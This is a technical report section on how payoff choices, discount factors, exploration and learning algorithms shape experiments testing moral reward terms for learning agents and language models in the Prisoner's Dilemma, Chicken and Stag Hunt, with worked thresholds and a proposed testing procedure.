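On 5-3-1-0, the agent receives 5 for exploiting its opponent, 4.2 for mutual cooperation, 2 for being exploited and 1.4 for mutual defection. Payoffs in this order make the game Chicken, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Any weight between 1/4 and 2/3 has this effect on 5-3-1-0. Two agents with identical moral rewards could settle into a pattern in which one always exploits the other, because neither could raise its reward by changing only its own move. An experimenter might conclude that the defector had failed to learn the moral term,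 although both agents are following it correctly.

The gap between the two thresholds depends on how greed (T − R) compares with fear (P − S). Let g and f stand for greed and fear, each divided by R − P. The thresholds are g / (1 + f) with a cooperator and f / (1 + g) with a defector. If greed is larger than fear, as in 5-3-1-0, weights between the thresholds produce Chicken. If greed and fear are equal, the thresholds are equal too, and the agent switches from always defecting to always cooperating at a single weight.

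If fear is larger, weights between the two thresholds produce a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's move and mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses such a matrix, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which are equivalent to payoffs of 10-8-4-0. The thresholds are 1/4 with a cooperator and 2/3 with a defector, the reverse of those for 5-3-1-0. At w = 0.4, an agent should therefore cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors (computed here).

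The other two matrices belong to a simpler family, used in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the opponent a benefit b. That paper fixes c at 1 and varies b. The 4-3-2-1 matrix is this game with b = 2 and two points added to every payoff. The 4-3-1-0 matrix has b = 3 and one point added. In this family the required weight is c/b (computed here). According to *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), when greed and fear both stay at 1, the dilemma weakens as R − P grows. By that measure, the 2024 agents faced an easier game than the 2023 agents.

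These differences don't appear under the utilitarian reward, because its weight of 1 is above every threshold in the table. In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, it would not be. A utilitarian agent needs the familiar condition 2R > T + S to cooperate with a cooperator, but it also needs T + S > 2P to cooperate with a constant defector. On a 5-4-3-0 matrix, the total is 5 if the agent cooperates with a defector and 6 if both defect, so the utilitarian agent should defect (computed here).

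Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, measure nearly the same thing in a different way. Their players commit to giving away a share of their rewards, and a game's "self-interest level" is the largest share they can keep while cooperation is still dominant. If each of two players keeps a share s and gives the rest to the other, each weights the other's points by (1 − s)/s relative to their own. The players can keep at most 2/3 of their rewards on 4-3-2-1, 3/4 on 4-3-1-0 and 3/5 on 5-3-1-0 (computed here). By this measure 5-3-1-0 is the hardest of the three games, because cooperation is dominant only when the weight reaches the higher of the game's two thresholds. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many steps, which have no four-cell matrix.

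Willis and colleagues also object to the usual moral reward because researchers who add an intrinsic reward often do not explain where it comes from, and a self-interested agent might have no reason to adopt it. This objection matters little in an experiment on the effect of a moral reward, because the experimenter imposes the reward, but it would matter to anyone who wanted independent parties to agree to one.

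### The smallest norm penalty

To deter a short-sighted learner from defecting, a norm penalty added to the game reward must exceed the one-round gain from defecting, which is T − R if the opponent cooperates and P − S if the opponent defects. Both gains are 1 on 4-3-2-1 and on 4-3-1-0, so the penalty must exceed 1 on either matrix. On 5-3-1-0 the gain against a cooperator is 2, so the penalty must exceed 2 to deter the learner whatever the opponent does (computed here).

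On the 5-3-1-0 matrix, a penalty between 1 and 2 would lead the learner to keep the norm with unreliable partners and break it with reliable ones (computed here). Suppose the opponent cooperated last time and will cooperate again with probability q. Before the penalty, defecting then earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, more than cooperating. With a penalty of 1.5, the learner cooperates only if q is below one half.

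The published penalties are well above these minimums. Tennant and colleagues used a penalty of 5 in 2023, but only as a replacement for the game reward, so the margin is irrelevant. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* uses a penalty of 3, both alone and added to the points of the 4-3-1-0 matrix. That is three times the minimum for that matrix and would also be enough for 5-3-1-0.

The margin disappears if the experimenter enlarges the payoffs without enlarging the penalty. In preparatory work for *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, the researchers tried payoffs from 0 to 100 as well as from 0 to 4. Multiplying 4-3-1-0 by 25 gives 100-75-25-0, where defecting gains 25 points per round. At that scale, a penalty of 3 would not change a short-sighted learner's best move (computed here). The weight w needs no such adjustment, because it multiplies the enlarged points.

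### Adding a constant or changing the scale

Adding the same number to all four payoffs doesn't change the differences between them, so a selfish player's best moves and the thresholds for w and the norm penalty stay the same. But the equality reward changes, because its formula divides by the total.

When one player exploits the other, the equality reward is 1 − (T − S)/(T + S), which is 0.4 for the payoffs 4-3-2-1. Subtracting one point from every payoff gives 3-2-1-0, which is the same game for a selfish player, but the equality reward for exploitation falls to 0. Adding ten points to the original payoffs gives 14-13-12-11 and raises the reward to 0.88, close to the 1 for a perfectly equal outcome (values calculated for this report). With a large enough constant, the equality agent would receive nearly the same reward for every outcome and so have almost nothing to learn from.

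The equality reward is also 0 for a mixed outcome on 4-3-1-0 and 5-3-1-0, since S is 0 in both. Against a constant defector, the equality-kindness mixture with β = 0.5 favours cooperation on 4-3-2-1, but on 4-3-1-0 it gives a reward of 0.5 for either move (computed here). An experimenter who used the 2023 mixture with the 2024 matrix would therefore no longer predict cooperation, even though the moral reward is defined the same way.

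The equality reward is undefined when both players receive zero, because its formula divides zero by zero. Some common versions of the game make this unavoidable. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets P to 0, so the error would occur every time both players defect. An experimenter who wants to use the equality reward should keep all four payoffs above zero and report any constant added to do so.

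Adding a constant to every payoff affects some other fairness rewards but not all. Inequity aversion uses only the differences between payoffs, so a constant has no effect on it. The angle in social value orientation depends on the ratio of the payoffs, so a constant changes it. Subtracting one point from every payoff in the 4-3-2-1 matrix lowers the weight a prosocial agent needs to prefer cooperating with a cooperator from about 1.85 to about 1.27 (computed here).

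Adding a constant to every payoff can even affect a selfish learner for a while, because Q-values usually start at zero. The 4-3-2-1 payoffs are all positive, so the first move the agent tries in a state looks better than the untried one. Subtracting five from each payoff makes them all negative, so the untried move looks better. This matters little if the agent explores heavily early in training, but with little exploration it could determine which strategy the agent settles on.

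Multiplying the payoffs by a positive number shouldn't affect play either, and it doesn't for a table of Q-values starting at zero, but it does for language models. Han and colleagues had five commercial models each play ten-round games against a copy of itself, and multiplied the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Across 10,000 games, every model's cooperation rate varied with the factor. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate ranged from 0.37 to 0.45, while Grok 4.20's ranged from 0.27 to 0.91.

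They also told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish, which is a rough counterpart to a moral term. At the two smallest factors, where no penalty in the prompt exceeded 1, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation rate was 0.46 lower with the "cooperative" instruction than with the "selfish" one. At the larger factors, it was 0.22 higher. An experiment that used only one scale could therefore have found either a positive or a negative effect. The design does not show whether the models reacted to the size of the numbers or to how they were written, such as the decimal points in small penalties. The experiment also involved no training, so it is evidence about prompts and not about rewards.

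### Greed, fear and the control games

An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has two separate reasons to defect, greed and fear, and a moral reward might remove only one of them. Control games with only one of these motives help to show which. Such games can still be social dilemmas under the definition in *Fairness over Equality* (2026). Chicken, which Tennant and colleagues call the Volunteer's Dilemma, involves only greed, while the Stag Hunt involves only fear. The Stag Hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

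The payoffs in the 2023 study were as follows.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The Stag Hunt and Chicken are closely matched controls for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt is the Prisoner's Dilemma with R raised from 3 to 5. Chicken is the Prisoner's Dilemma with P lowered from 2 to 0 and then one point added to every payoff. A weight above 1/2 on the opponent's points makes cooperation dominant in all three games (computed here). The added point raises the equality reward for exploitation to 0.57 in Chicken, compared with 0.4 in the other two games.

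Two selfish agents never ended in mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they did in 21% of runs in Chicken. When a selfish agent played Chicken with an equality agent, the pair reached mutual cooperation in 34% of runs, and with each of the other moral types it was over 40%. In the Stag Hunt, a selfish agent reached mutual cooperation in 45% of runs with an equality agent and in over 55% with each of the others. Removing either motive for defecting, greed or fear, was therefore enough to get some cooperation from selfish agents.

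The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with one another in every run of all three games. These four types differed most from the selfish baseline in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, two utilitarian agents reached mutual cooperation 100 percentage points more often than two selfish agents there, and 79 points more often in Chicken (computed here).

The equality agents are the more interesting case. The table gives the share of runs that ended in mutual defection.

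| Pair | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 100% | 25% at most | 36% |
| Two equality agents | 50% | 40% | 48% |

Compared with the selfish baseline, the equality reward halved mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma but increased it in both control games. The equality agents behaved similarly in all three games, as expected, because their reward is always 1 for matching moves. The selfish agents' behavior accounted for most of the change. A researcher who ran only the Prisoner's Dilemma would therefore conclude that the equality reward reduces mutual defection, while running only Chicken would suggest the opposite.

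These percentages come from agents that had not finished learning. When Tennant and colleagues extended training from 10,000 to 50,000 rounds, the equality agents became fully cooperative in every run. The increase in the control games may therefore reflect slow learning more than the reward's eventual effect.

Incomplete learning probably affected the selfish agents too. In the Stag Hunt, an agent facing a steady cooperator earns 5 by cooperating and only 4 by defecting, yet selfish agents ended up exploiting moral partners in as many as 43% of runs. In Chicken, where defecting against a steady cooperator earns more than cooperating, they exploited the four cooperative types in only 56–57% of runs, which is also surprisingly close to half.

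The payoffs may explain this. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating and defecting both earn an average of 3 in the Stag Hunt and in Chicken (computed here). A selfish agent therefore has almost no reason to favour either move while its partner is still exploring. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating from the beginning. The selfish agent in the Stag Hunt learned to cooperate in every run against a fixed opponent that always cooperated, which supports this explanation.

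A different control matrix would avoid the problem. For instance, if R were raised to 7 in the Stag Hunt, cooperating with a random partner would earn 4 on average, while defecting would still earn 3 (computed here). It would then be harder to attribute a selfish agent's continued defection to its early experience.

A control game can also break the condition 2R > T + S. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* uses a Chicken game with T = 4, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0 to test whether trained language models carry their strategies over to new games. The two players earn 5 points in total if only one defects and 4 if both cooperate, so a utilitarian agent should defect against a cooperator.

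### Studies that vary the payoffs

Several recent studies test a range of payoffs rather than a single matrix. They mostly concern agents trained on game points, so they are more informative about the baseline than about moral reward terms.

The choice of matrix matters mainly because selfish Q-learners do not always defect. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) examines a family of Prisoner's Dilemmas in which raising a single parameter makes joint cooperation more attractive. Defection is dominant in all of them, yet the learners settled on mutual defection only when the parameter was low. At high values they cooperated imperfectly, in cycles. These agents had no memory of past moves, so retaliation cannot explain their cooperation. If an experimenter chose a matrix with a high value, the selfish baseline would already cooperate much of the time, and the moral term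 would appear to have little effect.

*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024) also varies a single measure of dilemma strength and repeats the sweep under three schemes for what players can observe. Varying one parameter is convenient, but if it changes greed and fear together, the results don't show the effect of each.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate parameters for greed and fear, each ranging from 0 to 1. It cites earlier findings that cooperation responds more strongly to fear than to greed, but its experiments keep the two parameters equal and so do not test this claim. The claim would be worth testing with moral agents because the formulas above treat greed and fear symmetrically, so any asymmetry would have to come from learning.

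*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a map of games that is convenient for such a sweep. It fixes R at 1 and P at 0, and varies T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, a range that includes Chicken and the Stag Hunt as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rescaled to the same R and P, the matrices compared here have the following positions (our calculation).

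| Matrix | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| 4-3-2-1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4-3-1-0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5-3-1-0 | 2 | −0.5 |

Of the payoff matrices on the map, greed and fear are both highest in the 4-3-2-1 matrix. Moral reward terms that fail with this matrix may still work with many of the others.

Experimenters can make the same check in games that have no written matrix. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) introduces two five-player environments and measures greed and fear in each. Copies of a language model, GPT-6-Luna, played fixed cooperating or defecting roles, and the researchers compared the average return of each role as the number of cooperators changed. In OpenHarvest, defecting gave a higher average return however many others cooperated, so both greed and fear were present. OpenCleanup had greed but no fear, because a lone cleaner had a higher average return than a player in a group of defectors. Apples grow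 there only if somebody cleans. A moral reward that worked only in OpenCleanup might therefore have no effect on fear.

### A procedure for choosing and varying the matrix

An experimenter could proceed as follows. The numbers in the example are computed here.

1. Write down T, R, P and S and check that T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. If the reward uses the equality formula, add a constant so that all four payoffs are positive, and then leave that constant alone.
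2. Calculate the agent's reward in each cell under the moral term, along with any threshold for w, β or the penalty. Choose a setting well away from the threshold, since a small learning error near it could reverse the result.
3. Train the selfish baseline first. If it already cooperates often, lower R or raise P, keeping the order of the payoffs, until it defects reliably. The discount factor and the opponent also affect this step, so they should stay fixed while the payoffs change.
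4. Add a second Prisoner's Dilemma for which the moral term predicts a different move. With w = 0.4, for example, use both 4-3-2-1 and 4-3-1-0. An agent that cooperates on both, or on neither, contradicts the prediction.
5. Add a matrix in which greed and fear differ, such as 5-3-1-0. At w = 0.4 the agent should do the opposite of what a constant opponent does.
6. Remove one motive at a time. Raise R above T for a Stag Hunt and lower P below S for Chicken, changing nothing else. Check what each move earns against a random partner, and adjust the payoffs if the two are equal.
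7. Repeat one matrix with a constant added, and again with every payoff doubled. If the reward includes a fixed penalty or bonus alongside the game points, double that as well. For the weighted reward neither change should affect the final strategy, so a difference points to the learning algorithm or to an error in the program.

This comes to seven matrices: three Prisoner's Dilemmas, two control games and two altered copies. Running a selfish and a moral agent 100 times each on every matrix takes 1,400 runs, or 14 million rounds at the 2023 length. An ordinary computer can run these quickly for an agent that uses a table of eight Q-values. A language model has to generate an answer every round, so a more realistic minimum is steps 1 to 4 plus the doubled matrix from step 7, which is included because Han and colleagues found scale effects.

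## The learning algorithm and the selfish baseline

A selfish agent may cooperate without any moral reward. If its opponent punishes defection, an agent that gives enough weight to later rounds earns more points by cooperating. The test therefore needs a baseline that has learned to maximise its own points. A short-sighted or badly trained baseline may defect where a competent selfish agent would cooperate. The experimenter would then credit the moral reward with cooperation that self-interest alone would have produced.

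### When a selfish agent should cooperate

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat and both players have just cooperated. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the agent's last one, so the agent needs to decide just two things: what to do after its own cooperation and what to do after its own defection. From this starting point, its choices can lead to only three patterns of play. With discount factor γ, the patterns have these values:

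- Cooperate in every round: R / (1 − γ)
- Defect in every round: T + γP / (1 − γ)
- Alternate, starting with defection: (T + γS) / (1 − γ²)

Steady cooperation is at least as good as steady defection when γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), and at least as good as alternation when γ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S). To match both, the discount factor γ must be at least the larger of these two thresholds. All values in the table are computed for this report.

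| Matrix | To match steady defection | To match alternation | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3-2-1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4-3-1-0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5-3-1-0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The numbers in the last column equal the weights w that a short-sighted agent must give to the opponent's points before it cooperates with a cooperator. On 4-3-2-1, the agent loses one point by cooperating and gives the opponent two. A short-sighted agent with w above 1/2 accepts this because it values the opponent's gain, while a selfish agent accepts it because tit-for-tat returns the two points one round later, when they are worth 2γ. A selfish agent with γ = 0.9 therefore treats tit-for-tat much as a short-sighted agent with w = 0.9 would, and an observer cannot tell from their moves against this opponent which of them has the moral reward.

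*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) works out the best reply to tit-for-tat at every discount factor. With some payoffs, a selfish agent should alternate between defection and cooperation at intermediate discount factors. On 5-3-1-0, it should always defect if γ is below 1/4, alternate if γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperate if γ is above 2/3 (computed here from the paper's formulas). An experimenter who chose γ = 0.5 would see the selfish agent cooperate in half of all rounds and might mistake this for incomplete learning.

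When fear is larger than greed, the intermediate behaviour is different. On the 10-8-4-0 matrix from the study of payoff scaling, an agent with γ between 1/3 and 1/2 should repeat its own last move (computed here). It keeps cooperating once it has started, but does not return to cooperation after it defects. Whether it looks cooperative at the end of training therefore depends on its last few exploratory moves.

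### The mismatch in the 2023 study

With the 4-3-2-1 matrix, Tennant and colleagues used γ = 0.9, well above the threshold of 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns a discounted total of 30, compared with about 25.8 for alternation and 22 for steady defection (calculated for this report). Yet they report in their appendix that the selfish agent defected against tit-for-tat in every run.

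A short-sighted learner would do exactly this. In Chicken, one of the two control games, it would defect after cooperating, because tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and defecting then earns 5 rather than 4. After defecting it would cooperate, because tit-for-tat is about to defect and cooperating then earns 2 rather than 1. In the Stag Hunt, the other control game, it would repeat its last move, because matching tit-for-tat's next move earns more in that round. The table compares these predictions, all computed for this report, with the best reply at γ = 0.9.

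| Game | Best reply to tit-for-tat at γ = 0.9 | Short-sighted learner against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always cooperate | Always defects |
| Chicken | Always cooperate | Alternates between defecting and cooperating |
| Stag Hunt | Always cooperate | Repeats its own last move |

The selfish agent's reported behaviour against tit-for-tat fits the right-hand column in all three games. This does not prove that the program ignored later rewards, because other faults can produce the same moves.

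Slow learning, for instance, could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma result, because the relevant gap in Q-values is much smaller than the gap between 30 and 22. A Q-value is the value of a move followed by the best possible play, so the agent compares steady cooperation, worth 30, with defecting once and then returning to cooperation, worth 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2. The difference is only 0.8 (computed here).

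Defection also has an early advantage. All the Q-values begin at zero, and the agent learns about the extra point from defecting before it learns about the punishment. If the agent updated its eight entries equally often, cooperation would overtake defection after about 145 updates per entry, or around round 1,160. By then, however, exploration has fallen slightly below 100%, so the agent is already choosing defection a little more often. Its entries for defection therefore get more updates, which keeps them higher because every value is still climbing from zero. In a rough calculation with average update rates, defection stays ahead in every state until round 10,000, even though γ is 0.9. Both estimates are this report's own calculations. Chance could still push individual runs into cooperation, so the early advantage is only a possible cause that needs checking.

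The final Q-table would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the agent keeps defecting, its value for defecting after mutual defection should end up near 20 if it discounts later rewards at 0.9, or near 2 if it gives them no weight (computed here). The study's code is public in the moral_choice_dyadic repository, so other researchers can rerun the agent and print the table.

Nothing general prevents a Q-learner from finding the right answer here. Sandholm and Crites reported in 1996 that all their Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, even though the learners differed in how much history they saw, how long they explored, and whether they stored values in a table or a neural network.

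The mismatch matters most for comparisons that involve tit-for-tat. If a moral agent cooperates with tit-for-tat and the 2023 selfish agent does not, the difference is real, but a selfish agent that had found its best reply would have cooperated too. The mismatch affects the result for two selfish agents less. They always ended in mutual defection, and the thresholds for pairs of learners, discussed below, give good reason to expect even far-sighted selfish learners to defect against each other on this matrix.

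### Exploration and unfinished learning

When Tennant and colleagues held exploration at 5% throughout, pairs of selfish agents no longer always ended in mutual defection. About a third of runs ended that way. In another third, the first agent exploited the second, and in the remaining third, the second exploited the first.

The 5% of random moves cannot explain such a large change. If both agents had learned always to defect, each would defect in 97.5% of final rounds, and about 95% of runs would end in mutual defection (computed here). Many of the agents must therefore have learned something else. One possible reason is that an agent exploring at 5% tries its less favoured move only about once in 40 rounds. Since the payoffs are all positive and the Q-values start at zero, an agent that happens to cooperate early may keep cooperating with a defector for a long time before it learns that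 defecting gives a higher payoff.

A selfish baseline's results can therefore be perfectly uniform under one schedule and badly divided under another, even with the same matrix, discount factor and reward. The moral reward would appear to prevent exploitation if the moral agent were compared with the 5% baseline, but to prevent mutual defection if it were compared with the baseline from the main 2023 schedule.

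The length of training also affects the results. The equality agent still exploited cooperative opponents in 15–20% of runs after 10,000 rounds, but cooperated fully after 50,000.

The learning rate and discount factor explain why 10,000 rounds may be too few. When a move leads back to the same state, each update closes only α(1 − γ) of the remaining gap between the Q-value and its final level. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.1%. An agent that always moved at random would update each of its eight Q-values about 1,250 times in 10,000 rounds, closing about 71% of the gap. In 50,000 rounds it would close more than 99% (all figures calculated for this report). Raising γ makes the agent more far-sighted but also slows its learning, so experimenters who change it should check again that training is long enough.

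More training does not help if the agent never gets the experience it needs. Usui and Ueda trained a selfish Q-learner against grim trigger, with payoffs of 6-4-1-0 and a discount factor of 0.2. The agent should defect under these settings, because defecting on a cooperator is worth 6.25 and cooperating only 5.25, but it learned to cooperate.

This happens because grim trigger defects forever once its opponent defects. The agent can therefore defect against a cooperating opponent only once, and it updates the value of that move only once. With Usui and Ueda's learning rate of 0.2, a single update from zero raises the value to about 1.2 (computed here), far below the value the agent has learned for cooperation. When Usui and Ueda made the grim-trigger player choose the wrong move 1% of the time, cooperation could restart by accident, which gave the agent more chances to try defecting. It then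 learned to defect, as the theory predicted. Without those errors, an experimenter could have concluded that the selfish agent was disposed to cooperate, when it had only run out of chances to exploit its opponent.

### Selfish learners that cooperate with each other

Two selfish learners can also sustain cooperation between themselves. Usui and Ueda examine all 16 conditional policies that never randomise and find that only three are best replies to themselves in every state over a range of discount factors: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift. Tit-for-tat fails because, after a single defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns exploiting each other indefinitely, and either could do better by cooperating twice in a row to restore mutual cooperation.

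Always defect is an equilibrium at any discount factor γ. Grim trigger is an equilibrium if γ > (T − R) / (T − P). Win-stay-lose-shift requires γ > (T − R) / (R − P) and 2R > T + P. The table applies these conditions to the three matrices, with values calculated for this report.

| Matrix | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4-3-2-1 | γ above 1/2 | Never |
| 4-3-1-0 | γ above 1/3 | γ above 1/2 |
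| 5-3-1-0 | γ above 1/2 | Never |

On 4-3-2-1 and 5-3-1-0, an agent that keeps defecting against win-stay-lose-shift receives T and P in turn. This averages 3 points per round, the same as mutual cooperation. Because the larger payoff comes first, no discount factor below 1 makes cooperation the better choice. On 4-3-1-0 the average falls to 2.5, so a sufficiently patient agent cooperates.

Grim trigger is an equilibrium on all three matrices, but it sustains little cooperation when agents explore. Suppose both agents play it and explore 5% of the time. One of them defects by accident in about 5% of rounds, which ends cooperation. Cooperation restarts only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 1,600 rounds. The pair would spend only about 1% of its time in mutual cooperation (computed here). Two win-stay-lose-shift players return to cooperation two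 rounds after an accidental defection, because both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after.

For this reason, selfish pairs should mostly defect on 4-3-2-1 whether or not they look ahead, and the mutual defection in the 2023 study is a believable baseline. If the 2023 design, with its discount factor of 0.9, were repeated on 4-3-1-0, however, selfish learners could settle into stable cooperation, so the same baseline could not be assumed. The agents in the 2024 population study saw only their opponent's latest move, so they could not represent win-stay-lose-shift, which also depends on the player's own move.

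Learning can stop at an equilibrium, but selfish learners won't necessarily reach it. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that they can under certain conditions. One Q-table controls both players, and the agents begin by always defecting. The learning and exploration rates are small, and the starting Q-values are optimistic, meaning that some are higher than the agents' current play can justify.

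The following example illustrates their argument using the 4-3-1-0 matrix, γ = 0.9 and no exploration. The figures were chosen and computed for this report to satisfy their conditions. After mutual defection, the starting values are 16 for defecting and 15 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they are 26 for defecting and 25 for cooperating. After any other outcome, the agents also prefer to defect.

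1. Both players defect round after round. Mutual defection forever is worth only 10, so the value of 16 sinks. When it drops below 15, the agents try cooperating.
2. They now reach mutual cooperation, where they still prefer to defect. They alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth about 19.5 in this pattern, so the value of 26 sinks too.
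3. When it drops below 25, the agents cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. The value of doing so rises towards 30, and they have no reason to change again.

Both agents arrived at win-stay-lose-shift without a moral reward. Each change came because defecting turned out worse than its estimated value, so the starting values matter. If every value had started at zero, as in the 2023 study, the value of defecting after mutual defection would have risen towards 10 and the agents would never have tried cooperating.

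In simulations with γ = 0.6, Bertrand and colleagues found that low exploration and a low learning rate made cooperation more likely. When the agents took their less favoured move 20% of the time, no runs reached cooperation. With fully random play, the only stable outcome is always defect. But agents that play randomly at first can still learn to cooperate later, because a random opponent cooperates half the time and leaves the agent with fairly high Q-values. Bertrand and colleagues therefore trained a neural-network learner against a random opponent, then let it play itself while exploration fell to 1%. It changed from always defecting to win-stay-lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

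Their proof depends on both players sharing a Q-table. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two separate learners that use an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. Its updates use the average value of the next state under the agent's current policy, including exploratory moves, instead of the value of the best move. They set R = 1 and P = 0, and in one version of the game they set T = 1.5 and S = −0.2.

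Barfuss and Meylahn separate the learning process into parts to find out which produces cooperation. They first derive when win-stay-lose-shift is stable given exploration. With payoffs rescaled to 4-3-1-0, their condition is γ > 0.5 / (1 − ε)², where ε is the share of moves the agent chooses at random. At γ = 0.9, the strategy is stable if ε is below about 25% (computed here from their formula).

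Barfuss and Meylahn then remove the randomness from learning by replacing each update with its average. In this idealised version, at most 40–50% of random starting values lead to win-stay-lose-shift, provided that the learning and exploration rates are below about 0.1. When they restore the randomness by letting agents learn from limited batches of experience, the share that reaches win-stay-lose-shift rises above 80%. They suggest that noise moves learners out of always defect and grim trigger more easily than out of win-stay-lose-shift. In the simulations, the share of pairs in the other two strategies first rises and then falls, which is consistent with this explanation, but they present it as a hypothesis.

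The version that learns after every round needed around a million rounds to start cooperating, 100 times as many as the 2023 study used. Learning from batches reduced this to around 100,000. The same selfish agents could therefore count as defectors in a short experiment and cooperators in a long one. Some cooperation also breaks down. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes transient or metastable cooperation, which can last a long time before it ends, in learners that choose higher-valued moves more often instead of always taking the best one.

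Together, these results show that patience is necessary but not sufficient for cooperation between selfish learners. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) likewise links learned cooperation to how heavily agents weight future rewards. But the outcome also depends on the payoff matrix, the starting values, the exploration rate and the number of rounds, none of which involves morality.

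Learning can also stop at outcomes other than cooperation and defection. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* considers learners that remember one round and may randomise, in the family of games with a fixed cost and benefit that includes 4-3-2-1. According to earlier work that it cites, two such players have four types of symmetric equilibrium: both cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or both use "equalizers", strategies that give the opponent the same long-run payoff whatever the opponent does. A selfish learner facing an equalizer has no reason to prefer one policy over another, so its cooperation rate is not evidence about its reward.

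### Learners that anticipate the opponent's learning

An ordinary learner treats the opponent's policy as part of the environment. It may adapt to changes in that policy, but it does not account for how its own behaviour causes them. Opponent shaping is a family of methods that build this influence into the agent's learning rule, while the agent still maximises only its own points.

The approach began with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), in which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced an algorithm known as LOLA. Let θ₁ stand for the numbers that define the agent's policy, θ₂ for those that define the opponent's, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase

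V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂.

Here ∇V₂ is the direction of change in θ₂ that most increases the opponent's own reward, and η is the size of the opponent's learning step. Since ∇V₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can change what the opponent learns next.

The 4-3-2-1 matrix shows why LOLA can produce cooperation. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates and with probability q after the opponent defects. By cooperating, the opponent gives up one point now and gains 2(p − q) points on average in the next round. If γ = 0.9, the opponent's learning moves towards cooperation when 1.8(p − q) exceeds 1, so p has to be at least about 0.56 higher than q. This threshold was calculated for this report and assumes that the opponent's other moves stay the same. A LOLA agent benefits from creating this difference because a more cooperative opponent increases its own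 future points, whereas an ordinary learner gets no immediate benefit.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues found that two LOLA agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually learned to reciprocate, much like tit-for-tat, while two ordinary learners mostly defected. The rewards were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the algorithm.

The same ability can also be used to exploit opponents. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues treat the opponent's entire training as one long game and train an agent to play it. The agent learned to exploit ordinary learners. Later work has aimed at simpler and more efficient methods. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025), Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues make an agent more likely to repeat actions that benefit both sides when the interaction so far has gone well. They derive this rule, which resembles a norm of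 reciprocity, from each agent's interest in its own reward.

Experimenters should therefore use the same algorithm for the moral agent and the selfish agent they compare it with. If a moral LOLA agent cooperated and a selfish Q-learner defected, the algorithm alone might explain the difference. Opponent shaping is also a useful additional baseline because it is demanding. If selfish LOLA agents cooperate on the same payoff matrix as the moral agents, the moral reward may still make cooperation faster or more reliable, but the experimenter cannot claim that cooperation required it.

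### Baselines for a sound test

An experimenter should test a selfish baseline before comparing anything with it. The simplest test is to train it against fixed opponents for which the best reply is known, then turn off exploration and check whether it plays that reply. The table gives the best replies, computed for this report, when play starts from mutual cooperation.

| Opponent | γ = 0, either matrix | γ = 0.9, 4-3-2-1 | γ = 0.9, 4-3-1-0 |
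|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Random | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Tit-for-tat tests whether the agent looks ahead, which the first three opponents cannot do because defection is always the best reply to them. Win-stay-lose-shift is a useful second test on 4-3-1-0. On 4-3-2-1, however, the values of cooperating and defecting after mutual cooperation differ by only about 0.05 (computed here), so a small learning error could reverse the agent's choice.

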